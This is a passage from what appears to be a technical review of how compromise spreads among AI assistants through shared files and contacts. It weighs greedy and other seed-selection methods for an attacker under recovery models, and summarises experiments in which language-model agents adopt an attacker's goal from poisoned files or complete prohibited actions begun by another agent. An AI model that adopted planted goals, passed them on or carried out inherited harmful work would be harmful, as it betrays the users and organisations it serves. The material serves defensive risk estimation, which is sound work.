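- **Reshuffling:** the rate is zero at r = 0 and rises with r, as the contacts of one layer tell less and less about those of the next.

The last of these is probably the easiest for a company to check. Assistants that work with the same colleagues every day are closer to r = 0 than assistants that join a new project each week.

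### Greedy seeds rarely shrink the outbreak

For the remaining tests, Erkol and colleagues switched to a measure that takes less computation, the share of cases in which adding a seed makes the outbreak smaller. They justify the switch by showing that this loss rate varies with size, layers and density in much the same way as the violation rate.

Losses are frequent in random networks and not negligible in the real ones when seeds are chosen at random, but they almost disappear with greedy selection. On 2,000 random networks with λ = μ = 1, the loss rate under greedy selection was close to zero for the early choices and rose only after many seeds had been chosen. At lower values of both parameters, the paper states without showing the data that losses are almost absent until 10% of all agents are seeds. For the real networks, the results section calls losses "almost nonexistent" under greedy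 selection, while the abstract states that violations were never observed.

Greedy selection would show few losses even if harmful seeds were common. It picks the candidate with the largest gain, so it causes a loss only when every remaining candidate would shrink the outbreak. If 20 of 100 candidates would shrink it, a random choice causes a loss 20% of the time, while greedy selection never does. The difference between random and greedy seeds is therefore partly a result of the selection method, and it can't show that the spread function has diminishing returns near the greedy choices.

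There is also a problem with the formula for the loss rate. As printed, it is 1 minus the share of runs with a gain above zero, so a seed that changes nothing counts as a loss. The difference can be large. Take a small version of the earlier example with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, in which three seeds each meet Z on Monday and Z meets one other assistant on Tuesday. Adding Z as a fourth seed has these effects:

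| Effect on the outbreak | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Smaller | 10.9% |
| No change | 76.6% |
| Larger | 12.5% |

The printed formula gives a loss rate of 87.5% instead of 10.9%, but the published plots probably count only true losses. In a very dense network at λ = μ = 1, one seed reaches everyone and a second adds nothing, so the printed formula would give 100%. Erkol and colleagues report that the loss rate behaves like the violation rate, which falls to zero in that case. If the plots also counted cases where an added seed leaves the outbreak unchanged, they would exaggerate the advantage of greedy selection, because it avoids useless seeds as long as any candidate adds something.

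### Single runs and averages

The guarantee concerns the average outbreak size, but the violation and loss rates count single runs. The loss rate doesn't show whether the average falls, because it ignores how large the losses are. In the same example, adding Z makes the outbreak smaller in 10.9% of runs but raises the average from 4.31 to 4.38 agents. With ten assistants on Tuesday, as in the original example, adding Z makes the outbreak smaller in about 22% of runs and lowers the average by 0.5 agents.

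A low violation rate can therefore occur alongside a serious violation on average. If v adds 200 more agents to the larger set in 1% of runs and one agent fewer in the other 99%, the violation rate is 1%, but v adds about one more agent to the larger set on average. The rate rules out a violation on average only if it is exactly zero over all possible runs, as it is in the fixed-network proof.

This objection applies to the results for intermediate values of λ and μ, but not to the plotted tests of greedy selection, which cover only the extreme case λ = μ = 1. Nothing is random at those values once the network is given, so a single run gives the average.

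### Comparison with exhaustive search

The comparison with the best seed set is stronger evidence because it measures the result of greedy selection directly. Erkol and colleagues tried every set of two to five seeds in ten of the real networks, and every set of two to four seeds in random networks of 200 agents. The table gives the average outbreak from greedy selection as a percentage of the average from the best set.

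| λ | μ | Real, 2 seeds | Real, 5 seeds | Random, 2 seeds | Random, 4 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
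| 0.10 | 0.25 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Greedy selection's lowest average scores are 98.2% of the best on real networks and 97.1% on random networks. Both are far above the 63% that the theorem would guarantee if it applied. Random seeds scored well below 63% on the same task, so greedy selection's high scores don't just mean that any seeds would work well.

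Some of the settings for random networks were easy, however. A compromised agent stays active for 1/μ steps on average, so with d contacts per step it compromises at most λd/μ others on average. Even in the densest networks tested, where d = 2.5, this limit is 0.5 or 0.625 in the three settings where greedy selection scored 100.0%, and at least 1 in all the others. When the limit is below 1, outbreaks soon die out and those from different seeds seldom meet. The best seed set is then close to the set of best individual agents, which greedy selection finds easily.

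The real networks were a harder test because blocking is most common above the critical transmission probability. Going by the critical values in the 2020 paper by Erkol and colleagues, 81 of the 90 combinations of network and setting lie in that range.

No network can score above 100%, so the averages limit how low any single score could be. If ten real networks average 98.2%, none of them can be below about 82%, which is well above the 67% that the theorem guarantees for five seeds on a submodular function. The average for the random networks allows lower scores. These networks cover 14 combinations of density and number of layers. With one network per combination, an average of 97.1% could include a network at 59%, which is below the 68% guaranteed for four seeds. With more networks per combination, a single one could score even lower.

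The number of seeds is a tighter restriction. The primary school, the largest real network in this comparison, has about 6.6 billion possible sets of five. Erkol and colleagues left out the high school with 327 people and the email department with 309 because of their size. In the random networks, greedy selection began to cause losses only after choosing many seeds, and no exhaustive search covers budgets that large. At λ = μ = 1, the average for real networks falls from 99.0% with two seeds to 98.2% with five. The guarantee for submodular functions also falls as the budget grows, so this slight decline is not a sign of trouble, but it can't be used to predict the result with 20 or 50 seeds.

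These percentages are for greedy selection that evaluates every remaining agent in each round. The CELF shortcut skips some of these evaluations, which is unsafe under recovery because an agent's gain can grow from one round to the next. A defender who uses CELF might miss seeds that full greedy selection would find.

### Whether the spread function is "effectively submodular"

Erkol and colleagues conclude that the spread function, although not submodular, behaves as if it were when greedy selection picks the seeds. They call this effective submodularity, and attribute it to greedy selection avoiding agents whose early recovery would block later spread. They expect any method that measures outbreak sizes directly to avoid such agents too.

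The explanation fits the low loss rates, but it covers only blocking that hurts the attacker, and blocking can also help. In the constructed 111-agent network, seeding a keeps x clean until x can reach 100 others. The benefit appears only when s is also a seed, so greedy selection doesn't find it. Exhaustive search would find such combinations, but it beat greedy selection by only 1–3% on average, so helpful blocking must have added little in these networks, at least with up to five seeds. This result comes from human contact patterns and random networks, and it could hold even if the spread function is not close to submodular.

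Greedy selection does very badly on the constructed network, yet the network would pass the test that Erkol and colleagues applied to greedy selection. The two greedy choices add 6 and then 5 agents, so the total never falls and the gains shrink as they would for a submodular function.

A more informative test would check the inequality used to prove the guarantee. At each stage, the gains from adding each of the best seeds separately must sum to at least the remaining gap to the best outbreak. In the constructed network, after greedy selection has taken its first seed, the best two seeds would separately add 5 and 2 agents, and their sum of 7 is far below the gap of 105 − 6 = 99. The same check could be run on the ten real networks for which exhaustive searches have already found the best seeds. The proof would explain greedy selection's good results if the inequality held throughout, but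 not if it often failed.

### Near-optimal results on other problems

A score of 98% is also not distinctive enough to show that a function is submodular or nearly so. Balkanski, Qian and Singer (2021), in *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization*, measured how well greedy selection does on submodular functions. They couldn't find the best sets in large datasets, so they computed an upper limit on the best result instead. Their method calculates a lower limit on the number of choices needed to reach a given value. If reaching 14 agents takes at least four seeds, for example, the best three must reach fewer than 14. Greedy selection almost always achieved more than 85% of the upper limit and often more than 95%, and its share of the true best result is at least as high.

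Greedy selection normally beats its worst-case guarantee of 63% by a wide margin, so the guarantee is a poor predictor of ordinary performance even where it applies. A defender can also use the method of Balkanski and colleagues to tighten the cap on the best seed set. The method requires a monotone submodular function, so it can't be used directly under recovery with immunity, but it can tighten the cap from a model that keeps the guarantee. In the earlier example, greedy selection averaged 12 agents under clearing without immunity, which gave a cap of 17. If the method shows that 12 is at least 95% of the best possible on this network, the cap falls to 12.6.

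Greedy selection can also do well without submodularity. *Deterministic & Adaptive Non-Submodular Maximization via the Primal Curvature* (2017) describes a non-submodular problem on which greedy selection did no worse than a more elaborate approximation algorithm. The paper's theoretical bounds quickly approach zero as problems grow, so they don't explain the result. However, *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* proves that some "almost" submodular spread functions are still very hard to approximate. That result is for fixed networks, but it is a reason not to infer a guarantee from a low rate of submodularity violations.

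Scores may also be high because many seed sets are almost equally good. In a review, Yanchenko, Murata and Holme (2023) describe simulations by Murata and Koga under permanent infection, in which the choice of seeds mattered less at high transmission probabilities because many sets led to similar outbreaks. In that case, a method that misses the best set still does almost as well. This can't fully explain the results under recovery, because random seeds did poorly there.

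### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the exhaustive comparison under recovery since 2022. The closest later test on temporal networks, *BOPIM* (Yanchenko, 2023), used four networks of physical proximity with 64 to 199 people. Its method fits a statistical model to the outbreaks from a few seed sets and uses that model to choose which set to simulate next. After simulating only 25 sets, it found seeds that spread almost as far as those from greedy selection, while random seeds always did worst. It was also up to ten times faster than greedy selection.

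These simulations all use permanent infection, for which the guarantee holds anyway, and they compare the new method with greedy selection, not with the best possible seeds. They give some support to Erkol and colleagues, who expect that other methods based on measured outbreaks can match greedy selection. They also show how uncertain the choice of seeds can be. In 50 runs on the smallest network with a budget of five, Yanchenko's method included the same person every time, but the third, fourth and fifth most frequent choices appeared much less often than the top two.

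*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (September 2026) compares greedy selection with the exact optimum, using an exact algorithm for directed trees, networks in which influence only flows along branches. On synthetic trees, greedy selection came very close to the optimum, with small gaps in a few cases. The exact algorithm was also faster, by a margin that grew with the budget. The trees don't change over time, so these results don't show whether recovery and time-ordered contacts make greedy selection perform worse.

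More sceptical views rest on theory. In their 2025 survey, Zahoor and colleagues call greedy algorithms less reliable on temporal networks because most spreading models there lack the properties behind the guarantee. They make the same point about recovery in their paper on reactivation. For the small budgets in the exhaustive comparison, though, greedy selection fell short of the best seed set by at most 3% on average.

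### From people to AI agents

All the real networks record contacts between people. Erkol and colleagues treated emails as two-way, so a compromise could pass from the recipient back to the sender. This matters when applying the results to agents, because file sharing between assistants is one-way. Blocking depends on which routes exist and when, so it could be more or less frequent on one-way networks, and the simulations don't show which.

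Dropping quiet layers removes time when compromised agents would have recovered without contacting anyone. For example, an assistant whose user is on holiday may have its memory cleared before it shares another file. Merging contacts into windows also hides differences in how active links are, and Erkol and colleagues warn that their framework would probably describe spreading poorly on networks where those differences are large. Networks of assistants may well have such differences, since an assistant that runs an hourly report writes far more often than one that prepares the annual budget.

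If cleared agents stay as vulnerable as before, the guarantee applies and a defender doesn't need these simulations. If they become immune, the simulations support using greedy selection to estimate the worst case, but they don't provide an upper limit. Suppose greedy selection finds three seeds that lead to 12 compromised agents on average. If the company's contacts resemble those in the study, the best three seeds probably average only slightly more, about 12.2 if greedy selection achieves 98% of the best result. In a company with 30 agents, a defender can check this by simulating every set of three seeds. This takes about 8 million short runs, at 2,000 per set, and reveals any better combination that greedy selection missed.

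## Simulations: what the attacker must know about order and timing

Greedy selection did well in the exhaustive comparison, but it used every future contact and the exact values of λ and μ. In their 2020 paper, Erkol and colleagues used the same 12 records of human contacts to measure how much an attacker loses by choosing seeds with less information. They found that when agents can recover, the first layer of contacts alone is a good guide to the best seeds, but a complete map of contacts without their times is a poor one.

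### How the order of layers moves the critical rate

Erkol and colleagues' estimates of the critical transmission probability, above which outbreaks can take over a network, rise with μ, because agents that recover sooner have less time to spread the compromise.

| Network | μ = 0 | μ = 0.25 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| High school, 2011 | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.116 |
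| Workplace (92 people) | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.308 |

A transmission probability of 0.1 is above the critical value in the primary school at every recovery probability. In the workplace, it is above the critical value when infection is permanent but below it when μ = 0.25.

The critical value also depends on the order of the layers. When Erkol and colleagues shuffled the layers of the 2011 high school network without changing the contacts inside them, the critical value changed. The effect was stronger at high recovery probabilities.

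A rough calculation shows why. Suppose every assistant has 20 contacts on one busy day and 2 on each of two quiet days, always with new partners, and λ = 0.1. Under one-shot transmission, and ignoring overlaps, a single seed leads to 1 + 2 + 0.4 + 0.08 = 3.48 compromised agents if the busy day comes first. If it comes last, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 1.32, because few agents are still spreading by then. Under permanent infection, the number of compromised agents triples on the busy day and grows by 20% on each quiet day, so the total is 4.32 in either order.

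*The Structure of Spreading on Temporal Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the threshold in random temporal networks. The formula accounts for both the number of contacts agents have and the time between those contacts.

### Choosing seeds with less information

Erkol and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing seeds.

| Method | Contacts used | Order known | True λ used |
|---|---|---|---|
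| Greedy, full information | all | yes | yes |
| Greedy, approximate probabilities | all | yes | yes |
| Greedy, shuffled layers | all | no | yes |
| Greedy, first layer | first layer | no | no |
| Greedy, random layer | one random layer | no | no |
| Greedy, merged map | all, merged into one layer | no | no |
| Adaptive degree, first layer | first layer | no | not needed |
| Adaptive degree, merged map | all, merged into one layer | no | not needed |
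| Random seeds | none | no | not needed |

Adaptive degree picks the agent with the most connections, removes it from the network, recounts the connections and picks again. It needs no model of how the compromise spreads.

With four recovery probabilities, and λ at half, exactly or twice the critical value, the 12 networks gave 144 settings. Each method chose up to 10% of the people as seeds. The researchers then simulated outbreaks from these seeds on the true network with the true probabilities. A method's score is

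$$p = \frac{\sum_{v=1}^{V} f(B_v)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} f(G_v)},$$

where B_v is the set of its first v seeds, G_v is the set of the first v seeds chosen greedily with full information, and V is 10% of the people.

When λ and μ were both small, many of the methods scored almost as well as full information. As μ grew, the methods without reliable knowledge of the first layer scored 10–20% lower than they had at low μ. Methods that used only the first layer, including adaptive degree, still did well. Adaptive degree did better on the first layer than on the merged map in every regime except two, both with permanent infection and λ at or below the critical value.

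The shuffled-layer method did poorly even though it had every contact and the true probabilities, which shows that the order of contacts matters. Greedy selection on the merged map also lacked this order, but it had no end date for the outbreak either and assumed the merged map's critical transmission probability, so the missing order may explain only part of its losses.

The first layer matters so much because recovery limits how long a seed can spread the infection. In a network with 11 layers, the first layer accounts for 9% of a seed's spreading time if infection is permanent, 26% at μ = 0.25, 50% at μ = 0.5 and 100% at μ = 1. Under one-shot transmission, a seed with no contacts in the first layer reaches no other agents, however many connections it has on the merged map.

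More computing power can't make up for the missing information. The approximate method replaces simulation with a quick calculation of each agent's probability of compromise. It treats agents as independent, which overstates outbreaks. Suppose A is compromised with probability 0.5 and meets B twice, compromise is permanent, and transmission is certain. Either both end up compromised or neither does, so the true probability is 0.5 for each. The approximation gives 0.75 because it counts the chance that B compromises A, even though B could only have been compromised by A. Even so, the seeds it selected were usually about as good as those from full simulation, and sometimes slightly better.

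The scores understate the losses because the outbreak size includes the seeds. If 12 greedy seeds lead to an outbreak of 15 agents and another 12 seeds lead to 13.5, the second set scores 90% but compromises only half as many agents beyond the seeds.

An attacker who knows the first layer also knows future contacts, covering the next four hours in the high school data and the next 33 days in the email data. Erkol and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which the outbreak began at the third layer and the attacker might know only the first or second. Performance dropped significantly when the attacker did not know the third layer, and even a short delay between the last known layer and the start of the outbreak could matter.

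### Choosing from past contacts

Past contacts are a much better guide to choosing seeds when infection is permanent. Yanchenko, Murata and Holme (2023), in *Link prediction for ex ante influence maximization on temporal networks*, chose seeds from the early layers of eight networks and tested them on the later ones. On seven of the networks, the best of nine methods achieved at least 87% of the spread from seeds chosen with knowledge of the later layers. The figure was 99% for Bluetooth contacts among 703 people in Copenhagen, but about 67% on the remaining network, which had 64 people.

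One of the most reliable methods connected every pair with any past contact and ignored when the contacts happened. More elaborate methods tried to predict the later contacts, but none of the methods tested for accuracy identified more than 40% of them on any network. The important people apparently stayed much the same even though their individual contacts were hard to predict.

These percentages somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do. The best method differed between networks, and an attacker wouldn't know beforehand which one to use. The seeds chosen with knowledge of future contacts also weren't necessarily the best possible, because they came from greedy selection or a faster rule based on connections.

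Yanchenko and colleagues stress that their conclusions apply only to permanent infection. This limit makes their conclusions compatible with the results of Erkol and colleagues, who also found that the merged map could be useful at μ = 0, when compromised agents never stop spreading the infection. In that case, whether two agents meet at all often matters more than when they meet.

Michalski, Kajdanowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Seed Selection for Spread of Influence in Social Networks*, tested how finely to divide records of past contacts when choosing seeds. They used five records of online communication, including company emails and Facebook posts. They divided the first half of each record into one, five or ten time windows and ranked people by their connections in those windows. The top 5% became seeds for an outbreak in the second half. A person became influenced when at least 75%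 of their contacts in the current window already were.

Seeds chosen from ten windows reached about twice as many people overall as seeds chosen from one. The table shows the Facebook results for the best ranking, which used outgoing connections, and for random seeds.

| Seeds | Ten windows | Five windows | One window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by outgoing connections | 3,512 | 2,998 | 1,500 |
| Random | 1,682 | 1,151 | 940 |

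The random row is puzzling because its total falls from 1,682 to 940, yet the number of windows used for ranking should make no difference if seeds are drawn with equal probability from the same people. Something other than the quality of the ranking must have changed too. Ranked seeds did 2.1 times as well as random seeds with ten windows, 2.6 times with five and 1.6 times with one. Time windows still help by this measure, but ten are no better than five.

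The benefit may also come partly from counting repeated contacts. Two people who write to each other in all ten windows count ten times in the finest division but only once on the merged map. Recency is another possible explanation, but Yanchenko, Murata and Holme point out in their review that the formula for the best ranking appears to contain an error. The formula is meant to favour recent windows, but as printed it gives the oldest window the most weight.

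Window length made no significant difference when the threshold was 33% or 50%. At 33%, the outbreak reached everyone it could in four of the five datasets, so better seeds could add little.

### Choosing when to start each seed

So far, all seeds have started at the same time. In theory, starting some later can enlarge an outbreak under one-shot transmission. Gayraud and colleagues measured this effect on three datasets.

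| Data | People | Layers | One layer covers | λ per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | 66 | 16 | 6 hours | 0.01 |
| Co-authors of computer science papers | 1,249 | 10 | 1 year | 0.1 |
| Student dormitory | 48 | 7 | 1 day | 0.01 |

One version of greedy selection started all seeds at the beginning. The other chose both the person and the layer in which to start, which raised the number of first-round candidates in the co-author network from 1,249 to 12,490.

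Choosing the moment as well as the people led to much larger outbreaks in the hospital and the dormitory, and to noticeably larger ones among the co-authors. Even simple rules that could choose the moment, such as taking the people with the most contacts in any single layer, beat greedy selection at the start. In the hospital and the dormitory, greedy selection at the start did about as well as random seeds, or worse.

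This doesn't show that random people make good seeds, because the random baseline also drew the starting layer at random. Most of its seeds therefore started after the first layer, and both networks became denser over time. The dormitory's first layer has few people and few contacts, so a one-shot seed that starts there can reach few people in its only chance to spread. A baseline of random people who all started in the first layer would have separated the effect of who is chosen from the effect of when they start. Slower recovery would probably reduce the advantage of waiting, since at μ = 0.25, for example, a seed that starts in the first layer has a 75% chance of still spreading in the second.

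Blocking also appeared in the dormitory data. When seeds were chosen by their number of contacts, adding seeds sometimes shrank the outbreak. With only one attempt per pair, timing had no noticeable effect. Gayraud and colleagues think this was because transmission probabilities varied too little between layers.

They also tested seeds chosen from the merged map. Under one-shot transmission, the merged map overstated the outbreak about tenfold, and its seeds did worst of all when they started at the beginning. The same seeds did much better when each started at its own best moment, and in the dormitory they came second only to greedy selection of both person and moment. The merged map was therefore useful for choosing people but not for choosing when to start them. Under the threshold models, its seeds did well without any choice of timing.

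Zahoor and colleagues also warn against static maps in their 2025 guide, which uses contacts among 86 people in rural Malawi. Their experiment is weaker evidence on the choice of seeds, because they ran the same seeds on the static and the time-ordered network. The outbreaks differed in size, which shows that the static map gives the wrong outbreak size but not that other seeds would have done better.

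An attacker may also wait to see how far the compromise has spread. In experiments by Michalski, Jankowski and Bródka (2020), described in the review by Yanchenko, Murata and Holme, seeds started one at a time, and each new seed was the best-connected person not yet reached when the previous seed's spread ended. This reached fewer people at first than starting all the seeds together, but more in the long run, because no seed went to someone already reached. To use this rule, the attacker must be able to observe which agents are compromised. The rule also ignores overlap between hubs, so its advantage over greedy selection may be smaller.

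### Shortcuts that rank agents

Centrality measures score each agent by its position in the network and avoid simulating outbreaks. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Nodal Spreading Influence Using Partial Temporal Network*, asked how well such scores work when only nearby, early contacts are known. They looked at the first quarter or half of each outbreak period and at people within one to three steps of the candidate seed. Their most successful score for higher transmission probabilities is

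$$Z_i = \sum_{j} \alpha^{t_{ij}},$$

where the sum covers everyone whom i can reach through contacts in time order, t_ij is the earliest time at which i can reach j, and α is at most 1. With α = 0.9, someone who can reach five people at step 1 scores 4.5, while someone who can reach eight people at step 10 scores only 2.8. Early reach counts for more because those people then have time to infect others. At very low transmission probabilities, outbreaks rarely get past the seed's direct contacts, and simply counting contacts works better.

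These partial scores mostly ranked people better than classic centrality measures, even when those used the whole network. But Mao and colleagues chose α and the number of steps separately for each setting to match the true ranking as closely as possible, which an attacker couldn't do without already knowing that ranking. The study also covers only single seeds under permanent infection.

Urooj and Gillani (2026), in *Centrality Measures in Temporal Networks*, compared nine measures on contacts in a hospital ward, messages between students and trust ratings between Bitcoin traders. They used the top 5% on each measure as seeds. Spreading went furthest from seeds chosen by either temporal walk centrality, which counts the time-ordered routes that start from a person, or time-scale degree, which counts direct contacts and takes their duration into account. The two measures ranked people similarly,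 but time-scale degree was the fastest of the nine to compute, taking less than a millisecond per layer.

The comparison doesn't include greedy selection, so it can't show how much spread an attacker loses by using these shortcuts. It also leaves out recovery with immunity, testing only permanent infection and infection that people can catch again after recovering. Erkol and colleagues note that the order of layers matters much less in models that allow reinfection, so the best measures might also be different for agents that become immune after recovery.

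### What a diagram of agent connections leaves out

A diagram of an AI agent system may show which agents can message one another or share files, but not when. Suppose a reporting assistant writes to 20 colleagues, but only on day 10, while a scheduling assistant writes to 6 colleagues on day 1. On the diagram, the reporting assistant looks like the more dangerous seed because it has more contacts.

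With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, a reporting assistant compromised at the start has only a 7.5% chance of still spreading on day 10. It directly compromises 0.75 colleagues on average, compared with 3 for the scheduling assistant. That average would rise to 10 if infection were permanent or if the attacker waited until day 10 to start.

Relying on the diagram could therefore lead an attacker to waste a seed or a defender to leave the scheduling assistant exposed. But a defender who simulated only attacks that begin on day 1 would underestimate the risk from the reporting assistant. Which seeds are most damaging depends on when agents are in contact, how long a compromise lasts and whether the attacker can choose when to begin.

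Agents that run on fixed schedules may be easier to predict than the people in these datasets, which would make past records more useful to both attackers and defenders. None of these studies tested this. Defenders probably have an advantage because they can usually check their own systems' schedules and logs, while an outside attacker may know only roughly which agents are connected.

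## Laboratory experiments: how compromise passes between language-model agents

The theorems and simulations all assume a spreading rule. Experiments with language-model agents can show which rule real agents follow most closely, and so whether greedy selection is likely to keep its guarantee. That depends mainly on how long a compromise lasts, whether one exposure is enough to compromise an agent, and whether contacts change once some agents are compromised.

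In the largest of these experiments, compromised assistants behaved much as the permanent-infection model assumes, but nobody tried to clean them up. Other experiments found that uncompromised agents can correct the memories of compromised ones, and that beliefs can shift gradually. The guarantee is less certain to hold in those cases.

### Assistants that share files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports two sets of simulations. The first has 36 small settings, half in workplaces and half in private life, such as social gatherings. Each has 3 to 12 assistants, lasts 10 to 20 time steps and starts with one poisoned file. The researchers ran every setting twice with each of four language models. The second set has 12 runs, each with 30 assistants and three poisoned files. The researchers used another language model to judge which memories and files carried the attacker's goal.

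| Model | Clean readers of an infected file who adopted the goal | Compromised, small settings | Compromised, 30 assistants | Others compromised per early case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

Most assistants that read an infected file adopted the goal, but only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model. One reason is that compromised assistants put the goal into only 69% of their new files overall. The figure was 83–86% for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about half that for the other two models.

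The researchers fixed in advance which assistant would read or write which file at each step, so the contacts could not depend on which assistants were compromised. The proofs require this independence. Because the researchers imposed it, the experiment can't show whether it holds in a real company, where people might stop sharing files with an assistant that behaves oddly.

### How long a compromise lasts

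The researchers followed 1,473 compromised assistants and found no measurable loss of the goal from memory at any interval up to 15 steps. If the probability of recovery per step, μ, had been 0.01, 86% of the assistants would still have been compromised after 15 steps, and with μ = 0.25 about 1% would have been. The measurements therefore fit μ = 0, at least over this period and as long as nobody edits the memories.

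Infected files also stayed in circulation, so in one run the spread from one of the three poisoned files resumed after stopping for 23 steps. In another run, an assistant read its poisoned file without adopting the goal, but three others later read the same file and adopted the goal. Those three and the assistants compromised through them made up 25 of the run's 28 compromised assistants.

The time-expanded graph needs copies of files as well as agents to represent compromise that spreads through files. An arrow runs from a file to each agent that reads it, and from an agent to each file it writes. Whether a newly written file contains the goal affects all its readers, so their chances of compromise are not independent. The proof still holds, because it requires only that the chance events don't depend on the choice of seeds.

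The measurements in *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggest that infection is permanent and the schedule of contacts is fixed. From this one can infer that greedy selection would keep its guarantee in these simulations, although the paper does not test for diminishing returns.

The attacker's instructions can be lost as assistants copy them from file to file. In the main experiments, compromised assistants used an outside service run by the attacker to restore the full instructions in each new file. Without this service, one poisoned file fully compromised an average of 21% of assistants running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Assistants one step from the poisoned file left the instructions out of 32% of the files they wrote, and those two or three steps away left them out of about 65%, although the figures for two and three steps are based on few files.

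Degraded copies could break the guarantee if an assistant that already holds one ignores a better copy that arrives later. An extra seed might then deliver a degraded copy first and so prevent a fuller compromise. If the assistant instead adopts the better copy, the extra seed doesn't hurt the attacker. The experiments don't show which of these happens.

### Whether one exposure is enough

In the 30-assistant runs, 286 assistants other than the seeds were compromised. Of these, 256 (90%) had read no file judged infected before the one that compromised them. If assistants needed two exposures, this share should have been close to zero.

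However, this figure is weaker than it looks because the judge apparently labelled the source file for only 24 of the transmissions in these runs, so many assistants may have had earlier exposures that nobody recorded. The small settings provide better evidence. In those, the researchers counted only clean assistants that read files with a known label, and 69–100% of them adopted the goal. In the larger runs, nearly all compromised assistants adopted the goal on or shortly after their first turn, which left little time for repeated exposure.

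Some assistants resisted several times. One assistant running on GPT-5.6 Luna read six infected versions without adopting the goal. If each reading had independently had a 69% chance of compromising it, the probability measured in the small settings, this would happen less than once in a thousand cases. Some assistants or tasks are therefore probably harder to compromise than others. Fixed differences like these don't threaten the guarantee, because one can draw each assistant's resistance before the outbreak.

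The guarantee might not hold if a second exposure worked better than the first, but the paper does not report success rates for first and second exposures separately. Such an effect would matter less for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the first exposure already has a high success rate, but it could still matter for the more resistant models.

### How much the extra seeds added

Each of the 12 larger runs used three poisoned files, but in 10 of them more than half of all compromised assistants traced back to a single file. The median share was 73%. Four of the 36 seed assistants never adopted the goal, but every run produced a large outbreak. The researchers conclude that the additional files served mainly as backups.

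That fits diminishing returns, but these shares don't measure marginal gains. Suppose two seeds would each reach the same 20 assistants, one of them a step earlier. The earlier seed gets credit for all 20 and the other for none, although removing the earlier one would hardly change the outbreak. Measuring a seed's marginal gain would require running the same schedule again without it.

The same caution applies to the three most prolific spreaders. They directly compromised 19, 16 and 12 other assistants, but some of those assistants would probably have been compromised by another source a little later. Transmission was also less concentrated on GPT-5.6 Luna, where no assistant compromised more than three others and the top 20% caused 49% of transmissions, compared with 65–80% for the other models.

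A more careful choice of seeds could have added little. Across the 12 runs, 318 of 360 assistants became compromised, an average of 26.5 out of 30 per run. No seed set can compromise more than 30, so the seeds used achieved at least 88% of the best possible average. Greedy selection with three seeds guarantees only 70.4% of the best possible average.

These seeds were also better placed than purely random ones. The researchers drew them at random but kept them far apart in the network. They built the schedules so that 65–80% of assistants were within three steps of a seed and every assistant could receive the compromise through at least two independent files. In an ordinary company, three random assistants might reach more of the same assistants and miss whole departments.

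The choice of seeds would matter more if the attacker had limited time. By step 20, the compromise had reached 28% of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna and 36–43% on the other models. If the security team always wiped every memory and file at step 20, an attacker could gain a lot by choosing seeds that spread the compromise faster, even if the final outbreak would have been about the same size with other seeds and no wipe.

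### What clean-up would change

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, propose a model in which agents do recover from unsafe behavior but gain no permanent immunity. An agent can start behaving unsafely by itself or after exposure to another agent's work. It later recovers by correcting itself or because someone isolates or resets it.

The experiments measure only whether an exposed agent goes on to act harmfully. Each agent took over unfinished work in which another agent had begun a prohibited action, and the researchers recorded whether the new agent carried it out. For comparison, the researchers also gave the agents ordinary tasks and direct requests for the same action.

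| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from 20 scenarios, each run once, so a single scenario changes the result by five percentage points. The results are consistent with the finding in *Share-Borne AI Virus* that one exposure is often enough. They also show that testing with direct requests can understate the risk, since GLM-5.3 carried out the action more than twice as often when it inherited the work than when it was asked directly.

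The experiments don't show how often agents recover. In 60 episodes where DeepSeek-V4-Flash received only part of the unfinished work, it never did harm, but it never completed the task safely either. It timed out in 22 episodes and left the matter unresolved in the other 38. Counting these as recoveries would greatly overstate the model's safety.

In the model of Wu and colleagues, doubling the speed of clean-up halves the reproduction number. A fall from 1.1 to 0.55, for example, would turn a growing outbreak into one that dies out. They warn that their measured rates of harm can't simply be used as λ, because an agent that acts harmfully may not pass the compromise on.

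The reproduction number doesn't depend on whether recovered agents can catch the compromise again, but the greedy guarantee does. The guarantee can hold when agents are cleared without becoming immune, but it can fail if they are also isolated. An isolated agent can neither catch nor spread the compromise, so isolation works like immunity while it lasts, and an extra seed can cause an agent to be isolated just before its most important contact.

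Even without isolation, the timing of clean-up can break the guarantee. If a security team clears each assistant a fixed time after its compromise, an extra seed can cause an important assistant to be compromised so early that the team clears it before it passes the compromise on. A wipe on a fixed date avoids this problem, but clearing assistants in response to alarms may not, because an assistant compromised for longer has had more time to raise an alarm.

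### When clean colleagues undo a compromise

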